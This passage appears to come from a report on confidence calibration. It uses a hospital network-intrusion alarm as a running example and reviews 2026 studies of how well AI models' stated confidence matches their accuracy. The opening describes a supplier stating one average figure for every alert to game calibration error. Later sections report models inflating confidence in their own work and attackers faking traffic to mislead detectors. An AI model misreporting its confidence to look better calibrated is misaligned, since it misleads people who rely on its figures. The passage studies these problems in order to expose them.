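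The hospital's supplier could use this trick to lower the ECE from 0.085 to 0.055, by having the system state its average figure, 0.83, for every alert. The product would look better calibrated, but the director would disconnect the network at every alert, because 0.83 is above the director's threshold of 0.80. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a doctor who assesses tumours. If a hospital judged the doctor by calibration error, the doctor would have a reason to report a risk that differs from their real estimate.

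Averaged two-bin calibration error divides the figures at a boundary, adds up the differences between figures and outcomes on each side, squares the two sums, and divides their total by the square of the number of cases. It then averages the results over all possible boundaries. With the boundary at 0.80, the hospital's figures predict 39 intrusions below it and 127 above it, while the actual counts were 42 and 113. The result for this boundary is (3² + 14²)/200² = 0.0051. The average over all boundaries is 0.0033, about five times the average that chance would produce if the system's figures were exactly right.

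Under this measure, no strategy has a lower expected error than stating the true probabilities. But always stating the correct base rate does almost as well, because it is calibrated. The measure removes the reward for dishonesty but doesn't test discrimination, so it can't replace the Brier score.

Alerts arrive one at a time, and a system that learns the outcome of each could choose later confidence figures to offset its earlier errors. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) develops measures for forecasts made in sequence under which honest forecasting is approximately the best strategy. One of its methods subtracts an allowance for sampling error, so that an honest forecaster is penalized little for bad luck.

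### What miscalibration costs a decision-maker

None of these measures uses the director's costs. As shown earlier, an error in the stated probability changes a decision only when it moves that probability across the threshold. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which rain forecasts have an ECE of 0.2, yet someone deciding whether to take an umbrella loses nothing by trusting them.

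Hu and Wu therefore measure how much better a person would do if the observed frequencies replaced the system's figures. The comparison below does this for the hospital's record, using the earlier penalties of 20 units for a needless shutdown and 5 for a missed intrusion.

| Figures the director uses | Alerts that lead to a shutdown | Total harm over 200 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| The system's figures, at face value | Those at 0.95 and 0.85 | 750 |
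| The observed shares | Those at 0.95 only | 675 |
| The base rate for every alert | None | 775 |

The director loses 75 units to miscalibration, all from the 60 alerts at 0.85, whose true share of 0.75 is on the other side of the threshold. The equally large error at 0.95 causes no loss. The last row shows why the Brier score can mislead someone with a particular decision to make. Always stating the base rate had a better Brier score than the system's miscalibrated figures, but it causes a greater loss at this director's threshold.

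A hospital that knows how harmful each type of error is can calculate this loss for its own decision. A supplier whose customers use many different thresholds needs a more general measure, such as Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss, which is the largest such loss over all possible decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Hu and Wu show that it lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. An ECE of 0.085 therefore allows a worst-case loss between about 0.007 and 0.17, which is why *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes ECE as only a loose upper limit on the loss.

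Decision loss and smoothed calibration error can give very different results. The system that states 0.501 for alarms that are always real and 0.499 for alarms that are always false has a tiny smoothed error, because both figures are very close to a calibrated 0.50. Its decision loss is large, because a director who takes the figures at face value never disconnects and misses every intrusion, while one who had learned what they meant would make no mistakes. The smoothed error correctly shows that the figures can be treated as 50-50 estimates, but the decision loss shows that they contain much more information. That information matters more to an authorizer, provided the record is long enough to show that the pattern is real.

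*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration decision loss can't be estimated reliably from a finite record. If every case has a different confidence figure, someone looking back can replace each figure with the actual outcome and make perfect decisions. A perfectly calibrated system whose figures lie between one third and two thirds would then appear to cause a loss of at least 1/9, however long the record.

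Bairaktari and colleagues avoid this problem by changing how the decision-maker uses the figures. The director would round 0.87 to a coarser value and act on that, so that many past cases bear on each decision. The lost precision seems acceptable, since few hospitals could tell 0.87 from 0.86 using their own records anyway. Binned ECE already offers a guarantee for decisions based on rounded values, but it needs about eight times as many cases to halve the estimation error. With their new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, the error falls at close to the best possible rate as cases are added.

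### The limit set by small samples

The director's 0.87 is closest to the alerts at 0.85, and 45 of those 60 alerts were real. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.63 to 0.84. The interval barely excludes 0.85, which is some evidence that the system is overconfident at 0.85. But it includes the threshold of 0.80, so there isn't enough data to determine whether the director should disconnect or refuse. If the observed share stayed at 75%, the whole interval would be below 0.80 only with about 250 alerts at 0.85, four times as many.

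The interval for the alerts at 0.95 runs from about 0.76 to 0.91, so 0.95 is fairly clearly too high, but it is again uncertain whether disconnecting is the better choice. Calculating the loss from miscalibration to the nearest unit, as in the table above, therefore makes the record look more informative than it is.

Rare errors are even harder to measure. Suppose a system states 0.99 and has never been wrong at that figure. If its true error rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be (1 − p)^n. To support an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, this chance has to be below 5% when p is 0.01:

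0.99^n < 0.05, which requires n of about 300

The rule of three, a shortcut, gives almost the same answer. After n cases without an error, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A single error among the cases raises the requirement to about 475 cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% requires about 2,995 cases without an error.

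AI systems are often tested on too few cases to establish a very low failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines tests of whether language models produce harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%. A model with a rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

A software company can collect 3,000 test cases, but a hospital that considers disconnecting its network six times a year would need 50 years to collect 300. Commanders and doctors who face rare, drastic decisions have a similar problem. The cases also have to be independent. If a faulty server sets off 100 alarms in one night, those alarms count as one case.

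### Calibration within subgroups

Even with enough cases, a predictor can be well calibrated overall but seriously miscalibrated for some of them. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease predictor that is calibrated for the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history. If those patients are few, they hardly affect the overall measure.

The hospital's alerts at 0.85 could contain such a split. Suppose 15 of the 60 alerts came from medical devices and only six of those were real, while 39 of the 45 from ordinary computers were real.

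| Source of the alert | Alerts at 0.85 | Real | Share real | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers | 45 | 39 | 0.87 | Disconnect |
| Medical devices | 15 | 6 | 0.40 | Stay connected |
| All | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | Stay connected |

Recalibrating the figure from 0.85 to 0.75 would make it correct on average but wrong for both groups. The director would stay connected every time, for a total harm of 225 units. Treating the two sources differently would reduce the harm to 150. The director would therefore want to know which kind of machine set off tonight's alert, as well as how often the system is right.

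*Multicalibration* is the stricter requirement that a system be calibrated within each of many subgroups. Gopalan and Hu note that the choice of subgroups depends on the data and computing power available, so it can't cover every group that might matter. Each division also leaves fewer cases per subgroup. With six real alerts out of 15, the interval for medical devices runs from about 0.20 to 0.64, wide but still entirely below the threshold. An analyst who checked 20 subgroups this way would expect about one to look miscalibrated by chance. It therefore helps to choose the subgroups before looking at the results, for reasons such as a known difference between the machines.

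### When outcomes are missing

In the invented record, technicians established the cause of every alert. In practice, a hospital may investigate thoroughly only after it has disconnected the network. The 60 alerts at 0.65 would then have no recorded outcomes, because the director would have refused to disconnect. The ECE for the remaining 140 alerts would be 0.10, and nobody would know that the system was underconfident at 0.65.

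Counting every alert without a visible attack as false would be worse. If 42 of those 60 alerts were real but only 12 intruders did anything noticeable, the record would show that 20% were real instead of 70%. The system would appear overconfident by 45 percentage points when it was actually underconfident by five.

The director's judgment can distort the record too. Suppose the director authorized only 40 of the 60 shutdowns recommended at 0.85, because something about the other 20 seemed doubtful. If 36 of the 40 were real intrusions and only nine of the 20 were, the record of authorized shutdowns would show 90% real intrusions, and the system would look slightly underconfident. A hospital might then conclude that it could safely disconnect at every alert of 0.85 without asking anyone. But the 90% would be partly due to the director's screening, since only 75% of all 60 alerts were real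 intrusions.

Missing answers cause a similar problem in tests of language models. When a model refused to answer a multiple-choice question, ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored the refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would have made the models that refused most often on hard questions look better than they were.

The hospital could instead investigate a random sample of the alerts it did not act on. If technicians examined 20 of the 60 alerts at 0.65 and found 14 real intrusions, the estimated share would be 70%, with an interval from about 48% to 85%. The sample has to be random because technicians left to choose would probably pick the most suspicious cases. This is feasible for a computer network because the logs are still there after someone refuses to authorize action. It is much harder for a military target that nobody struck, because finding out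 what was in the building may require access the military lacked, which is why it needed the system's estimate.

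## How well calibrated current AI systems are

Researchers tested many language models in 2026 and found that calibration depends heavily on the task. On short questions, the best models state fairly accurate probabilities. When models judge their own long work, they are often overconfident by 30 percentage points or more. In forecasting tournaments, teams of AI systems now score about as well as professional forecasters. Most of these tests used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the exact numbers will go out of date sooner than the differences between tasks.

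### Short questions

ConfidenceBench, a benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. Fifty are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table. Another 50 require precise arithmetic, and 50 ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The last 50 have practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

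Each model had to reply with a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and was told that 100 meant complete certainty and 25 a random guess among the four options. Fifteen models answered every question three times, and a human volunteer with internet access answered each question once, in one minute. The last column below gives the Brier score each would have received by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, for example 76% for Claude Opus 4.6.

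| | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Score from always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two leading models have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6's confidence figures better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer answered fewer questions correctly than either model but gained the most from varying the confidence figure and had the lowest calibration error of all, 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better by stating 55% confidence every time.

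Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. A model can miss this mark and still give informative confidence figures, because a random guesser is wrong three times out of four and can easily be accurate about that. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, which is still better than the 0.220 it would have scored by stating its average accuracy for every answer.

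The models were overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated a confidence either close to 25% or above 80% for nearly all its answers, and was severely overconfident about physical situations and words from books. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable questions, the strongest models stated about 25% confidence but were right far more often than that, perhaps because the answer options contained clues.

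Within each generation, larger models scored better than smaller ones. GPT-5 scored better with standard reasoning effort than with low effort (0.141). Release date was a poor guide, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the newest models and came last. A hospital therefore can't infer much from the name of the AI company behind its security product, because the supplier may have chosen a small, cheap model from a family whose largest version is well calibrated.

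One person wrote all 200 questions, and one volunteer is not enough to establish how well people do. The format is also easier than most real work, because the correct answer was always one of four options, whereas the true cause of the hospital's alarm may be something nobody has listed.

### Answers that depend on finding the evidence

An analyst usually has to find the relevant documents before answering a question. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested how this affects a model's accuracy and confidence. Sánchez wrote a collection of fictional financial documents and 41 questions about them. To determine whether a fund may buy more of a security, for example, a model might need the rules in force on a certain date, the clause on concentration, and the fund's current value, each from a different file.

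Six models answered every question three times under each of two conditions. In the clean condition, they could open only the files that contained the answer. In the buried condition, they had the whole collection, including many irrelevant files, and a limit on how long they could search. A model that reached the limit had to answer using what it had found. The models gave each answer with a confidence figure from 0 to 100 and a list of the files that supported it.

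Five of the six models also took a much easier test of reading values from pictures of charts. Comparing results on the two tests shows how two leading models' confidence changed with the difficulty of the task.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: average stated | GPT-5.6 Sol: correct | Claude Fable 5: average stated | Claude Fable 5: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
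| Documents, clean | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Documents, buried | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

(The last row leaves out four Fable 5 attempts that gave no confidence figure, all of them wrong.)

GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence regardless of the task. In the two document conditions, it stated at least 90% confidence for 241 of its 246 answers, and 82% of those 241 were correct. When the evidence was buried, it made three times as many searches and other tool calls, and it reached the search limit in 25 of its 123 attempts. Reaching the limit hardly affected its confidence, which was still at least 90% for 20 or more of those 25 answers, although only 11 of the 25 were correct.

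Fable 5 was closer to calibrated. Of its answers at 90% confidence or above, 95% were correct in the clean condition and 89% in the buried condition. Its average stated confidence for these answers was about 94% in both. It reached the search limit in more than half of the buried attempts and still got 72% of those answers right. However, burying the evidence lowered its accuracy by about nine points and its average confidence by less than four. It was also much too confident in the answers it rated in the 80s, only about 65% of which were correct.

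The group as a whole shared that weakness. Across all six models and both conditions, 149 answers came with a stated confidence of 80% to 89%, and 94 of them (63%) were correct. The director's 0.87 falls in this range, and if the true probability is 63%, the director should stay connected. An 85% from a model that usually states 95% or more may indicate serious doubt, but a reader who takes the number literally would not notice.

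Marking errors make some of these gaps look larger than they are. The grading program sometimes rejected correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". With the original marking, 72% of all wrong answers in the buried condition had a confidence figure of at least 80%. After a provisional re-marking, the share was about 50%. Sánchez also found that two of the 41 questions were faulty. Without them, the drop in accuracy from clean to buried is statistically clear only for Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro, not for GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5. The evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is overconfident about such documents is stronger than the evidence that burying them made it less accurate.

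The six models in the audit tended to get the same questions wrong. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.43 with the original marking and 0.21 after the re-marking, where 0 would mean unrelated errors. If a hospital checks one model's answer with a second company's model, agreement between the two therefore adds some evidence that the answer is right, but less than an independent opinion would provide.

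### Predicting and judging their own work

Models are less well calibrated when they estimate their chance of completing a long task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each, then spent up to three weeks working on them, with many copies in parallel. A computer checked the resulting proofs.

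Khaitan and colleagues removed eight conjectures that already had solutions and five that were badly stated. For the other 87, the model's average stated probability of success was 61.7%. If those probabilities had been well calibrated, it would have solved about 54, but it solved nine (10.3%). Solving nine open problems is impressive, but the forecast was very poor. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% on every problem.

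The ranking was more useful. The researchers measured it with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual measure of discrimination. Pairing each of the nine solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones gives 702 pairs, and the solved problem had the higher figure in about 71% of them, for an AUROC of 0.714.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
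| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

A mathematician with time for only 17 problems could have chosen the 17 that the model rated at 75% or higher and solved four. The other 70 yielded only five solutions. The 0.714 figure overstates how certain the ranking is, because five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely related problems, which leaves about six separate successes.

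The way the model chose the problems also made it look more overconfident. It was more likely to list problems it had overrated than ones it had underrated, so even a model that erred equally often in both directions would have looked overconfident on its own list. Similarly, if a security system alerts the director only when its figure is high, a disproportionate number of the alarms the director receives will be based on overestimates.

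According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a complete proof. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in programming. Three models attempted 100 software tasks that required changes to several files. After each attempt, another copy of the same model read the proposed change and estimated the probability that it worked.

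| Model | Average estimate | Tasks that succeeded | Average estimate when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 47% |

Discrimination was also poor, with AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, so these estimates would have been little help in choosing which changes to check. The models' estimates before any work began did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, but the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished solution can look convincing and draw attention away from how hard the task was. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it lacked information about a setting the task required. After reading a tidy but incorrect solution, it raised the estimate to 82%.

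Asking models for estimates partway through a task did not help much either. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell more on tasks where the model succeeded (46 points) than on tasks where it failed (38 points).

The best prompt instructed the model to look for bugs before stating its confidence. On one task, an ordinary reviewer approved a one-line change with 85% confidence. A reviewer instructed to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still drop the information and stated 25%, and the change did fail. The prompt reduced calibration error for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but it roughly doubled the cost.

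The prompt may have worked differently in different models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its confidence estimates by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so the prompt only made it less confident overall. Recalibration with past outcomes reduced its error much further, to 0.01. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, which suggests that they found real faults, but with 100 tasks this difference could also be chance. A hospital could reasonably have its system search for evidence against an intrusion before it reports an estimate, but should still expect the estimate to be too high.

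The three models were usually wrong even when they agreed. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

One cause of overconfidence may be that models favour their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a question and a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They presented each answer once as the model's own and once as the user's, and changed nothing else. The models rated every option both ways, including the wrong ones, so the answers presented as their own were no more accurate than those presented as the user's.

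On average, the six models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be their own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. A developer can easily reduce the problem by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, but this removes only part of the error. With or without the conversation format, the models were much less well calibrated after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant than before it.

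The effect is less consistent in larger commercial models. In a test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own solutions an average confidence of 74% and Gemini 3 Pro's 51%. Some of that gap was justified, because GPT's solutions worked more often over the full set of tasks. But Gemini gave its own solutions 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of solutions, so having each model check the other's work would not have produced reliable confidence estimates.

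### Forecasting tournaments

The results are much better when AI systems forecast public events. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs FutureEval, a continuing comparison of AI systems and people. Nobody knows the answers when the questions open, so a model can't have learned them in training. Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date.

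Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten AI systems, or bots, that did best on other questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. Metaculus scored the bots against the professionals on each question, and a negative average score means the bots did worse.

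The bots' average score against the human team was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark, which compared AI models with people who had outstanding forecasting records.

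These scores measure calibration and discrimination together. A team that stated 98% and was right only 82% of the time would score much worse than well-calibrated professionals, so the tie is good indirect evidence that the bots' combined probabilities are reasonable. The tie does not give a calibration error that a buyer could compare with the figures from the other studies.

The bots that tied with the professionals were also a selected team. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. A hospital that buys one product gets a single bot, and would need a tournament record to know whether that bot was among the top ten or the other 264.

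The forecasting bots had several advantages over the models in the earlier studies. They typically searched the news before answering, and many combined several forecasts. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots included instructions to consider how each outcome could happen and to give extra weight to the possibility that nothing would change. Bot developers could also learn from each season's results. And the bots were estimating something about the outside world, so their confidence couldn't be inflated by a bias toward their own solutions.

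Even within forecasting, AI systems that do well on one kind of question may not do well on another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year before it was published, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Researchers are still working on a better test of current systems. Many of a director's questions are conditional, such as whether patients will be harmed if the hospital disconnects its network.

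### Why calibration may not carry over

Distribution shift, the difference between a system's test cases and the ones it now meets, can greatly affect calibration. Someone who had tested GPT-5.6 Sol only on charts would have found it almost perfectly calibrated, since it stated 97.9% confidence and was correct 97.1% of the time. On documents it still stated 98% confidence, but was overconfident by 16 points. It was well calibrated on charts because they were easy, and it had not learned to lower its stated confidence on harder tasks.

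A shift can also cause trouble when the system interprets the evidence correctly. Suppose half of the alarms in the supplier's tests were real intrusions, and the pattern in tonight's alarm is 6.7 times as common in real intrusions as in false alarms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by the strength of the evidence:

odds = (0.50 / 0.50) × 6.7 = 6.7, so p = 6.7 / 7.7 = 0.87

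At the director's hospital, only 20% of alarms may be real, perhaps because its old equipment sets off so many false ones. If the pattern is just as informative there, the correct calculation is

odds = (0.20 / 0.80) × 6.7 = 1.675, so p = 1.675 / 2.675 = 0.63

The system would still output 0.87 unless someone gave it the local rate. This is the easiest kind of shift to correct, because the hospital only needs to know what share of its alarms are real.

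*Deception* is harder to correct because it changes how informative the pattern is. Suppose 87 of every 100 alarms at 0.87 are real. Then someone who wants the clinics to close sends traffic that imitates an intrusion, setting off 30 more false alarms. Now only 87 of 130 are real, or 67%. A real intruder can also disguise an attack as routine maintenance, so that the system gives it a very low figure. In both cases, the past record comes from before anyone had a reason to fake the pattern. An opponent can also change tactics after the hospital recalibrates.

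The studies above provide little evidence about deception because nobody in them was trying to fool the models. The irrelevant files in the document audit made evidence harder to find, but nobody had planted them to support a false conclusion. An army's opponent or a criminal gang would choose the deception most likely to work, so a calibration test without an adversary probably overestimates how well a system would perform against one.

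*Novel cases* cause a different problem. If the hospital installs a new kind of infusion pump, its traffic may resemble an intrusion only because no pump in the training data behaved that way. The classifier will still produce a probability, because its formula converts any score into one. A language model can detect that a case is unfamiliar, but it may still be overconfident. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra overestimated its chances of solving the open conjectures by a factor of six, even though they were unfamiliar by definition.

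*Missing data* may not lower a confidence figure either. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of searches, it was wrong more often than right but usually stated at least 90% confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked an important detail, such as the colour or size of a shirt. The models gave a separate figure for how incomplete the request was and, when that figure was high, asked the user for clarification. On the household tasks, this improved the models' scores by 73% compared with asking for a single confidence figure. The score combined how many incomplete requests the models caught with how many of their questions were justified. This suggests that an ordinary confidence figure is a weak warning of missing information, and that a system does better if its developers make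 it check.

### Which tasks support trust in the figures

A confidence figure deserves the most trust when the system has made many predictions of the same kind, people have learned the outcomes soon afterward, and nobody gains from misleading it. Suppose software estimates every morning the probability that a hospital's emergency department will be full by evening. After a year, staff can check its figures against 365 outcomes without needing a general benchmark, and they can recalibrate it if the pattern of admissions changes.

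The intrusion alarm has almost none of these advantages. Serious alarms are rare, the cause may take weeks to establish, and an attacker may be trying to manipulate the system. If an AI agent investigated the alarm and rated its own conclusion, the closest comparison would be the coding results, where the average estimated chance of success was two to three and a half times the actual success rate.

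Figures in the same briefing can therefore deserve different amounts of trust. If technicians restart the records system every month, an 80% estimate that it will be back within an hour can be based on past restarts, but an 80% estimate that the attackers will not return has no comparable record. The director should ask what past cases each figure is based on, particularly when the figures all appear in the same format.

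When a system's confidence figures are too high but still rank cases well, a hospital can use them to decide which of several alarms its technicians should investigate first. It would need to test the ranking too, because the models in the conjecture study had some ability to identify their successes and those in the coding study had very little. Choosing the order of investigation requires less of the system than disconnecting the network, because a wrong order wastes some of the technicians' time, while a needless shutdown closes clinics.

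## What a single confidence figure leaves out

A confidence figure on its own is a point estimate, with no range and no explanation of its basis. Even if the hospital's system had an excellent record, the director could not tell from tonight's 0.87 which claims the figure combines, whether those claims share the same evidence, or how much it might change if a technician spent ten more minutes on the logs.

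### Three claims in one figure

Suppose the system calculated its figure from three claims. The suspicious activity comes from an intruder (0.95), it has reached the clinical network, which carries patient records and monitors (0.93), and it is still going on (0.98). Multiplying them gives

0.95 × 0.93 × 0.98 = 0.87

This product is the probability that all three claims are true only if the claims are independent, as with the steps of an agent's task. Out of 100 such alarms, the first claim is false in five, the second in seven and the third in two. If no two errors fall on the same alarm, 14 alarms have a false claim and the probability that all three are true is 0.86. If the errors overlap as much as possible, only seven alarms have a false claim and the probability is 0.93. The director should disconnect either way. Dependence matters much more when the claims are less certain. Three claims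 at 0.80 each have a product of 0.51, but the probability that all three are true could be anything from 0.40 to 0.80.

Now suppose that all three claims rest on one server log, and that the system calculated each figure on the assumption that the log is accurate. If there is a 10% chance that the log is misleading, and the combined claim is false whenever it is, the probability falls to

0.90 × 0.87 = 0.78

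This is below the threshold of 0.80, so the director should stay connected. The doubt about the log appears in none of the three figures, so checking them one at a time would not reveal it.

Weak evidence can also seem strong when several findings come from the same log. A director who asks what else points to an intruder might be told that the activity has reached the clinical network and is continuing. If the log has recorded a contractor's security test as an attack, both findings come from the same mistake. A second log from a different machine would be a much better check.

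### The Petrov incident

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five missile launches, probably all because of one error. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on September 26. His job was to check satellite warnings of an American nuclear attack and pass them on. The system reported one launch, then four more. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that it gave the reliability of the alert as "highest". He told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew he had been right.

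Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer a likely explanation. The sun, the satellite on watch and an American missile field in Montana were in line at that moment. High clouds over the field could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it would have looked like the hot exhaust of a missile. As more clouds caught the light, the system would have counted more launches. If this is right, the second to fifth reported launches added almost no evidence that the first was real. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle, so that one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

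The high rating was one reason Petrov was suspicious. The signal had passed 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure that was possible in the circumstances. He also had information from outside the satellite system. Radar operators told him they had seen no missiles, and he believed that the United States would start a nuclear war with far more than five. The satellites were new, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes that 12 had already failed.

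The system undisputedly gave its top rating to a false alarm, but accounts of the night otherwise differ. Chatham House reports that other satellites' readings matched the warning, and it is unclear whether the warnings also went to the general staff automatically. Soviet policy was probably to wait for an actual attack before launching, so nobody knows how close the incident came to causing a war.

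Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. By the threshold formula, those odds justify calling the alarm false only if needless retaliation would be worse than failing to respond to a real attack. The system's rating did not measure how bad either error would be.

AI could make shared errors harder to spot. Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that errors from a flawed model could spread through connected military systems, and that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they see.

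### Probability of what?

A confidence figure can be accurate but give the probability of something other than what the decision maker needs to know. "Intrusion: 87%" on the director's screen could mean the probability that an intruder is anywhere in the hospital's computers, that one is active on the clinical network, or that disconnecting is the right decision. In the example above, the first probability is 0.95 and the second is 0.87. The director needs the second, because if the intruder has reached only the office computers, disconnecting those might be enough. The system can't calculate the third without the director's estimates of harm.

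The problem is harder when past decisions affected the recorded outcomes. Suppose the system predicts whether an alarm will end in harm to patients, based on 100 earlier alarms like tonight's. The hospital disconnected after 80 of them, and patients were harmed in four of those cases. It stayed connected after the other 20, and patients were harmed in 12.

- Harm after all alarms: 16/100 = 0.16
- Harm when the hospital stayed connected: 12/20 = 0.60

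The 0.16 is perfectly calibrated on this record, but the director wants to know what will happen if the network stays connected. The shutdowns prevented harm, which makes this kind of alarm look much safer than it is. The 0.60 is a better estimate if the 20 alarms after which the hospital stayed connected resembled the other 80. If it stayed connected because those 20 seemed mild, the risk tonight could be even higher.

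Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models account for this problem when they write prediction software. In one of their three settings, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate, and need to know the risk to a child if nobody investigates. The records include many children whom an investigation helped, so software trained on all of them can underestimate the risk for those children. One solution is to train the software only on cases that nobody investigated. The other settings were an extra-care programme for patients and a job-training programme.

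Eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote code for each setting, 30 times for each of seven versions of the request. The table gives the share of answers whose code would predict the right quantity.

| What the request contained | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the data | Six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| The task and the data | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
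| Also how the decision affects outcomes, in plain words | Six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Also how the decision affects outcomes, in plain words | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| The exact target, assumption and method | Six older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| The exact target, assumption and method | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models could solve the problem but often did not unless the request mentioned it. When given only the task and the data, they explained the problem but left it in the code in 57% of the child-welfare answers. In most of those answers, they warned that the code would not predict what happens without an investigation. An analyst who read the explanation would have seen the warning, but a director looking at the percentage in the finished software would not.

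Asking about the problem directly also helped, though the replies were not fully reliable. In a follow-up on child welfare, Zhang and Coston asked the six older models how confident they were that their choice of training data avoided the distortion. The models replied that their approach did not try to avoid it for 306 of 410 answers with the wrong target, and for 104 of 830 answers with the right one.

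The high scores for job training may partly reflect the models' familiarity with the source study, which researchers have discussed for decades. Zhang and Coston also examined the code without running it and did not test the models' own forecasts. The results are still a good reason for a hospital to write down exactly what a figure should predict before anyone builds the system.

Zhang and Coston describe a widely used health care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Its predictions appeared to match costs for both Black and white patients, but at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker. A calibration test against costs would not have revealed that costs were the wrong target.

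### Probability and analytic confidence

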